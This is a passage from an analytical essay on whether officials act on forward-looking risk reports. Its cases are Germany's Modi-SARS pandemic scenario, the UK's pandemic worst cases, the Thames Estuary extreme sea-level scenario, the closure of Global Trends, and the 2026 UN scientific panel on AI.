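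In 2022 Luke Kemp and ten colleagues used these counts in *Climate Endgame*, a paper calling for research on whether climate change could cause societal collapse or even human extinction. They wanted studies of how famine, extreme weather, war and disease might worsen one another, and they proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. Like Rudner, they argued that the size of the possible loss makes even an unlikely outcome worth studying.

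Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers already rely too heavily on extreme assumptions, above all the RCP8.5 emissions scenario, and that the risks should be neither understated nor overstated. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophe was still a neglected subject. Both sides can be right. A study that uses RCP8.5 in a crop model and finds lower wheat yields adds to the research on high emissions, but it does not show what would happen if harvests failed in several countries at once and their governments banned exports. More studies like this would not answer Kemp's question, and researchers can study that question without assuming that RCP8.5 is likely.

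### Counting false alarms

If false alarms were common and expensive, authors would have a good reason to leave out doubtful warnings. The best-known attempt to count them is in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of precautionary regulation had called false alarms, and judged that only four of them were. The four were a maize blight, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the 1976 swine flu, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

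In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled whether it was. In others, the government had never regulated anything, so the alarm had not led to needless rules.

The result shows that people often allege false alarms carelessly, but it does not show that false alarms are rare. The 88 cases came from complaints in the literature and from interviews, not from a sample of all warnings, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The definition also counts a false forecast, such as the one about the Himalayan glaciers, only if a government regulated something because of it. Some of the unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false alarms. The agency's volumes also describe warnings that governments ignored for too long, such as those about lead in petrol, but the editors chose these cases knowing how they had ended.

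A fair count would start with every warning that official bodies issued in some period and follow each one to its outcome. Even this count would not settle how many false alarms are too many, because that depends on how much harm they do. In the port city example, if a false alarm wastes only the $20 million, the report should include the warning even if 19 of 20 such warnings prove false.

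## Are forward-looking sections used by decision makers?

A warning is useful only if it might change what somebody does. In the port city example, a warning with a 10% chance of being right saves the city $22 million on average if the city responds by building a higher sea wall. If the chance of that response is only 10%, the average saving falls to $2.2 million.

### A pandemic among many possibilities

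The US National Intelligence Council began its Global Trends reports in 1997. A new edition came out every four or five years and looked fifteen to twenty years ahead, at developments that future officials might face. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a National Interest column republished by QOSHE, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar credits earlier editions with identifying a global pandemic as a possibility.

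A long list of possibilities will usually include some that come true, so the 2020 pandemic does not by itself show that Washington ignored a correct forecast. To show that readers failed, a critic would have to explain how an official ten years earlier could have told the pandemic apart from the possibilities that never happened. Health officials also had other warnings. In 1999 the World Health Organization recommended that governments plan for a flu pandemic, and many did, as Hall and Scheuermann recount in *Die Krise des Szenarios*.

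A bigger weakness was that Global Trends was not written for a particular reader. US intelligence agencies do not recommend policies, and the reports covered the whole world over two decades, which is more than any single department is responsible for. An official could agree with everything in them about pandemics without having any decision to make as a result.

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to cut her office by more than 40%, according to an ODNI press release (2025). She closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote Global Trends, and cancelled the edition it had already drafted. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and letting officials use it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team reviewed the draft and decided it broke professional standards to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the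 current President's national security priorities".

Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, saying the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends reports, breaking decades-old precedent*.

ODNI complained that the draft was poorly analyzed and that it conflicted with the president's priorities. Poor analysis would be a good reason to correct or withdraw a draft, but ODNI did not identify a faulty passage, and outsiders cannot check the report because it has not been published. Conflict with the president's priorities is not a fault under Directive 203, which requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, and a forecast that always agreed with its reader's priorities would be useless to him.

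The closure of the Strategic Futures Group was also part of a wider move away from long-range work. ODNI told its research agency, which had run the forecasting tournaments, to concentrate on near-term problems. Congress had closed the Office of Technology Assessment thirty years earlier after similar complaints of bias. The Strategic Futures Group was probably easy to close because no department needed the group's reports to do its own job.

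### The virus that Germany invented

The German federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013), a report to parliament, was much more specific. It describes two imagined disasters, a snowmelt flood and a pandemic. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the work on the pandemic scenario and named the imagined virus Modi-SARS. The institute gave it almost every feature of the virus that caused the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak, but made patients infectious as soon as they had symptoms.

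In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people through markets in Southeast Asia. Ten infected travellers, including a worker at a trade fair and a student returning from a semester abroad, bring it to Germany. Each patient infects three others on average, but 1.6 while officials close schools, cancel events and quarantine contacts. Those measures cut the number of people ill at the first peak from about 19 million to 6 million, and delay the peak from about day 170 to day 300. According to the report, officials could use the extra time to make and distribute protective equipment.

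In the report's scenario, a vaccine arrives after three years. By then Germany, a country of 80 million people, has had 78 million cases, because the virus mutates and can infect the same person again. At least 7.5 million people have died. Hospitals have turned patients away, and manufacturers have run short of medicines, protective equipment and disinfectant. The report noted that Germany had no guidelines for choosing whom to treat in a pandemic, and advised settling the question before a crisis.

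They called the scenario a reasonable worst case and estimated that it would happen once in 100 to 1,000 years, a 1% to 10% chance in any decade. They also wrote that nobody could predict which new disease would appear, or where or when.

Parliament received and published the report, and state health and disaster officials received the scenario through their working groups. According to the report's preamble, a political evaluation had to follow, in which the responsible authorities would decide which risks to accept and what to do about the others. Parliament's interior committee put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and discussed it once, on 17 June.

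In July 2020 the opposition Left party asked the German federal government what had followed from the analysis. The government replied that it knew of no evaluation by the states. It said it had no power to check what they had done, because the constitution makes the states responsible for disasters in peacetime and the federal government responsible for protecting civilians in war. It did not name any stockpile of masks or ventilators that had resulted from the analysis. The Left party also cited a trade association's complaint that the analysis had never reached the makers of disinfectant. The government answered that the report was public and any company could have read it.

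One part of the analysis did lead to action. The analysis had warned that illness would keep farm and food workers at home, especially at harvest time. The government said that a food supply law of April 2017 drew on this finding, along with other research. The law lets the federal food ministry control the production and distribution of food in a crisis. A federal agency under that ministry had written the food section, and the ministry could propose a law without waiting for sixteen states. But the law was also cheaper than a stockpile, since it mostly granted powers that the ministry might never use.

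After Covid-19 broke out, some people read the Modi-SARS scenario as proof that officials had planned the pandemic. *Das Pandemie Drehbuch* ("the pandemic script") treats the separation of technical analysis from political judgement as a way to let officials act without constraint. A University of Hamburg paper by Sommer (2020) has a section on whether Modi-SARS was a conspiracy.

Modi-SARS resembles the virus that causes Covid-19 because it was modelled on SARS, a close relative of that virus. But Modi-SARS kills one patient in ten, and the model treats all ages alike, whereas Covid-19 killed a much smaller share of patients, and most of those who died were old. Conspirators would also have been unlikely to publish their plan in the parliamentary record. The report called the virus hypothetical throughout, but this clear label did not prevent the misreading.

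In 2020 the government stressed that the two viruses were very different. That answers the conspiracy theory well, but it is a poor excuse for inaction, because hospitals would need masks in a pandemic of either virus.

### Britain's two worst cases

British officials used their scenarios, but the scenarios narrowed their planning. The government's national risk assessments describe a reasonable worst case for each kind of emergency. Before Covid-19, they included only two such cases for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, the flu pandemic scenario had 820,000 deaths and half the population falling ill, while the scenario for an outbreak of some other new disease had 200 deaths and 2,000 people falling ill. Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, fell between the two.

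Heather Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, found in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that officials had assumed flu could represent every pandemic. The Department of Health and Social Care had based its smaller scenario, for other diseases, entirely on SARS. Its expert committee had called an outbreak of that size probable, but had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The department still used that outbreak as its worst case, which implied that only flu could cause a pandemic.

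The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The flu scenario left out countermeasures because officials could not predict how well they would work. In the other scenario, a small system for basic contact tracing was enough to stop the outbreak. So neither gave planners a reason to build a large system for testing and tracing.

Officials had known about some of these problems. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, worried that people would mistake a worst case for a prediction. The risk assessments included a note that the scenarios were not predictions, but this did not make up for the scenarios that officials had left out. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, urged the prime minister in 2013 to use the assessments to prevent emergencies as well as to clean up after them. He repeated the advice to officials twice in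 2014, and told the inquiry that he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record".

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that the unit did not have the staff to prepare several pandemic scenarios. In Hammond's view, officials should use good risk assessments to identify the capabilities they need, then adapt them quickly to whatever happens. This is sensible if the scenarios show which capabilities to build. One more scenario, with a new coronavirus that spread as easily as flu, would have raised the question of how to trace contacts for thousands of times as many cases.

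Hallett recommended a wider range of scenarios, with more attention to prevention and to what the country could actually do. She also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that officials should give less weight to likelihood when setting priorities, since they can rarely estimate it well. Officials still have to consider likelihood, because they cannot prepare for every disaster they can imagine. It matters least for preparations that would help in many disasters, such as spare hospital capacity.

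The 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios. The UK's governments had responded to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations by January 2025, six months after Hallett's report. The German scenario had no such follow-up.

### An extreme scenario for the Thames

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates completed in 1983, protects London from storm surges in the North Sea. Its designers allowed for the slow sinking of south-east England but not for larger surges, and expected it to give enough protection until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning for the rest of the century.

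The University of Reading's *Assessing the effect of climate change on the flood risk to London* reports that the planners started with official guidance that implied a sea-level rise of about 90 cm by 2100, and later added an extreme case of 4.2 metres. At that level London might need a barrage to shut out the tide, costing about £10 billion. In 2005 the planners commissioned the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, and other researchers to find out what range was realistic.

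The researchers used several climate models to estimate the ordinary range. For the extreme, they relied on expert judgement and evidence of rapid sea-level rise in the distant past. They lowered the worst case from 4.2 to 2.7 metres. According to the Met Office, the 2.7 metres is the increase in the maximum water level, of which sea-level rise might account for up to 2 metres, though the university describes the whole figure as a rise in sea level.

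The work also contributed to the 2009 national climate projections. MCCIP (2021), a British partnership that reports on climate change at sea, gives the ordinary range for sea-level rise as 12 to 76 cm by 2095. The extreme scenario, H++, ran from 93 cm to 1.9 metres by 2100 and was "for the purposes of contingency planning only". It was considered unlikely but was not given a probability. Because it began above the top of the ordinary range, readers could not easily confuse the two.

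The planners kept 90 cm as their working figure and used the extreme scenario to test their options. They dropped the barrage and decided that London would not need a new barrier by 2030 but might need one by 2070. In this case the extreme scenario saved money because careful research replaced a higher figure with a lower one.

The planners also set up monitoring and rules for reviewing the plan, so that later officials could change course without first agreeing on the odds of faster or slower sea-level rise. Suppose London will need a new barrier once high water has risen by 1 metre, and that building it takes 20 years. If the water is rising by 12 mm a year, it will rise 24 cm during construction, so work has to start at 76 cm. If it is rising by 30 mm a year, it will rise 60 cm, and work has to start at 40 cm. To know when to start, officials only have to keep measuring the water level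 and how fast it is rising.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring report published almost ten years after the plan, used new projections of sea level, river flow and population to prepare a full review. The university wrote its account for a national exercise that rewards research influence, so it had a reason to emphasise its own. But it quotes the plan, in which the agency attributes the decision to drop the barrage to the lower worst case.

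### A decision, an owner and a trigger

One explanation for these results is that officials use a forward-looking section when it informs a particular decision, somebody is responsible for that decision, and an event or date makes them look at it again.

| Section | Decision | Owner | Trigger for review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends on pandemics | None in particular | Nobody in particular | A new edition every four or five years | Office closed in 2025 |
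| German analysis, health | Left to a later evaluation | Sixteen states | None reported | No known follow-up by the states |
| German analysis, food | A food supply law | Federal food ministry | None reported | Law passed in 2017 |
| UK worst cases | How to prepare for a pandemic | Department of Health and Social Care | Regular new editions | Plans for flu only |
| Thames extreme scenario | Flood defences to 2100 | Environment Agency | Water levels and a ten-year review | Barrage dropped |

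The examples fit the pattern, but five examples with known outcomes are weak evidence for it. The Thames planners asked for their scenario, so they were likely to use it whatever form it took. The sea also rises slowly enough for officials to wait and measure, whereas a new virus can fill hospitals within weeks. The German analysis gives a better comparison because both halves of the comparison come from the same document, with the same invented virus and the same label. Only the food section went to a federal ministry that could act on it, although passing a law was also the easier task.

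The explanation doesn't fully account for the British example, where officials prepared for the wrong pandemic even though the worst cases had an owner, a purpose and regular new editions. Each new edition kept the same two scenarios, even after MERS, another coronavirus, had spread between people. Officials update their numbers when a new edition is due, but an event such as MERS can lead them to ask whether they have the right scenarios.

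### The AI reports and the governments that received them

The UN's scientific panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres sent it to every government that morning with the message "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Governments were to discuss it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

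The panel deliberately made no recommendations. At the launch, recorded in a United Nations transcript, Bengio argued that advice would politicise the panel and damage its ability to present evidence. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said leaving out advice made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. When a reporter asked which commitment they would push for in Geneva, Ressa answered that prescribing policy was up to the member states. Another reporter pointed out that the US government had just withdrawn and then restored access to two of Anthropic's models, and asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, to which Bengio gave the same answer.

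That division of labour protects the panel, but it resembles the German one, in which experts described a risk and left others to evaluate it. A government can receive the report without giving any official the job of responding to it. Five months is too short to judge the result, since the German food law took four years and the Thames plan took ten.

News coverage has already dropped the conditions from some forecasts. UN News' *‘The science is here’* lists the panel's projection that AI agents will soon do days or weeks of programming work, but leaves out the condition that the current rate of progress continues. An official who read only the news story would not know to watch whether that rate holds.

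The panel could make its forecasts easier to use, without recommending a policy, by stating what governments would have to measure and how much warning each measurement would give. Suppose a government wants new rules in place before AI agents can reliably complete eight-hour tasks, and needs a year to write them. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every seven months, the government has to start writing when agents can handle tasks of about two and a half hours. If it doubles every four months, the government has to start at one hour. METR's May 2026 record of about three hours was already past both points.
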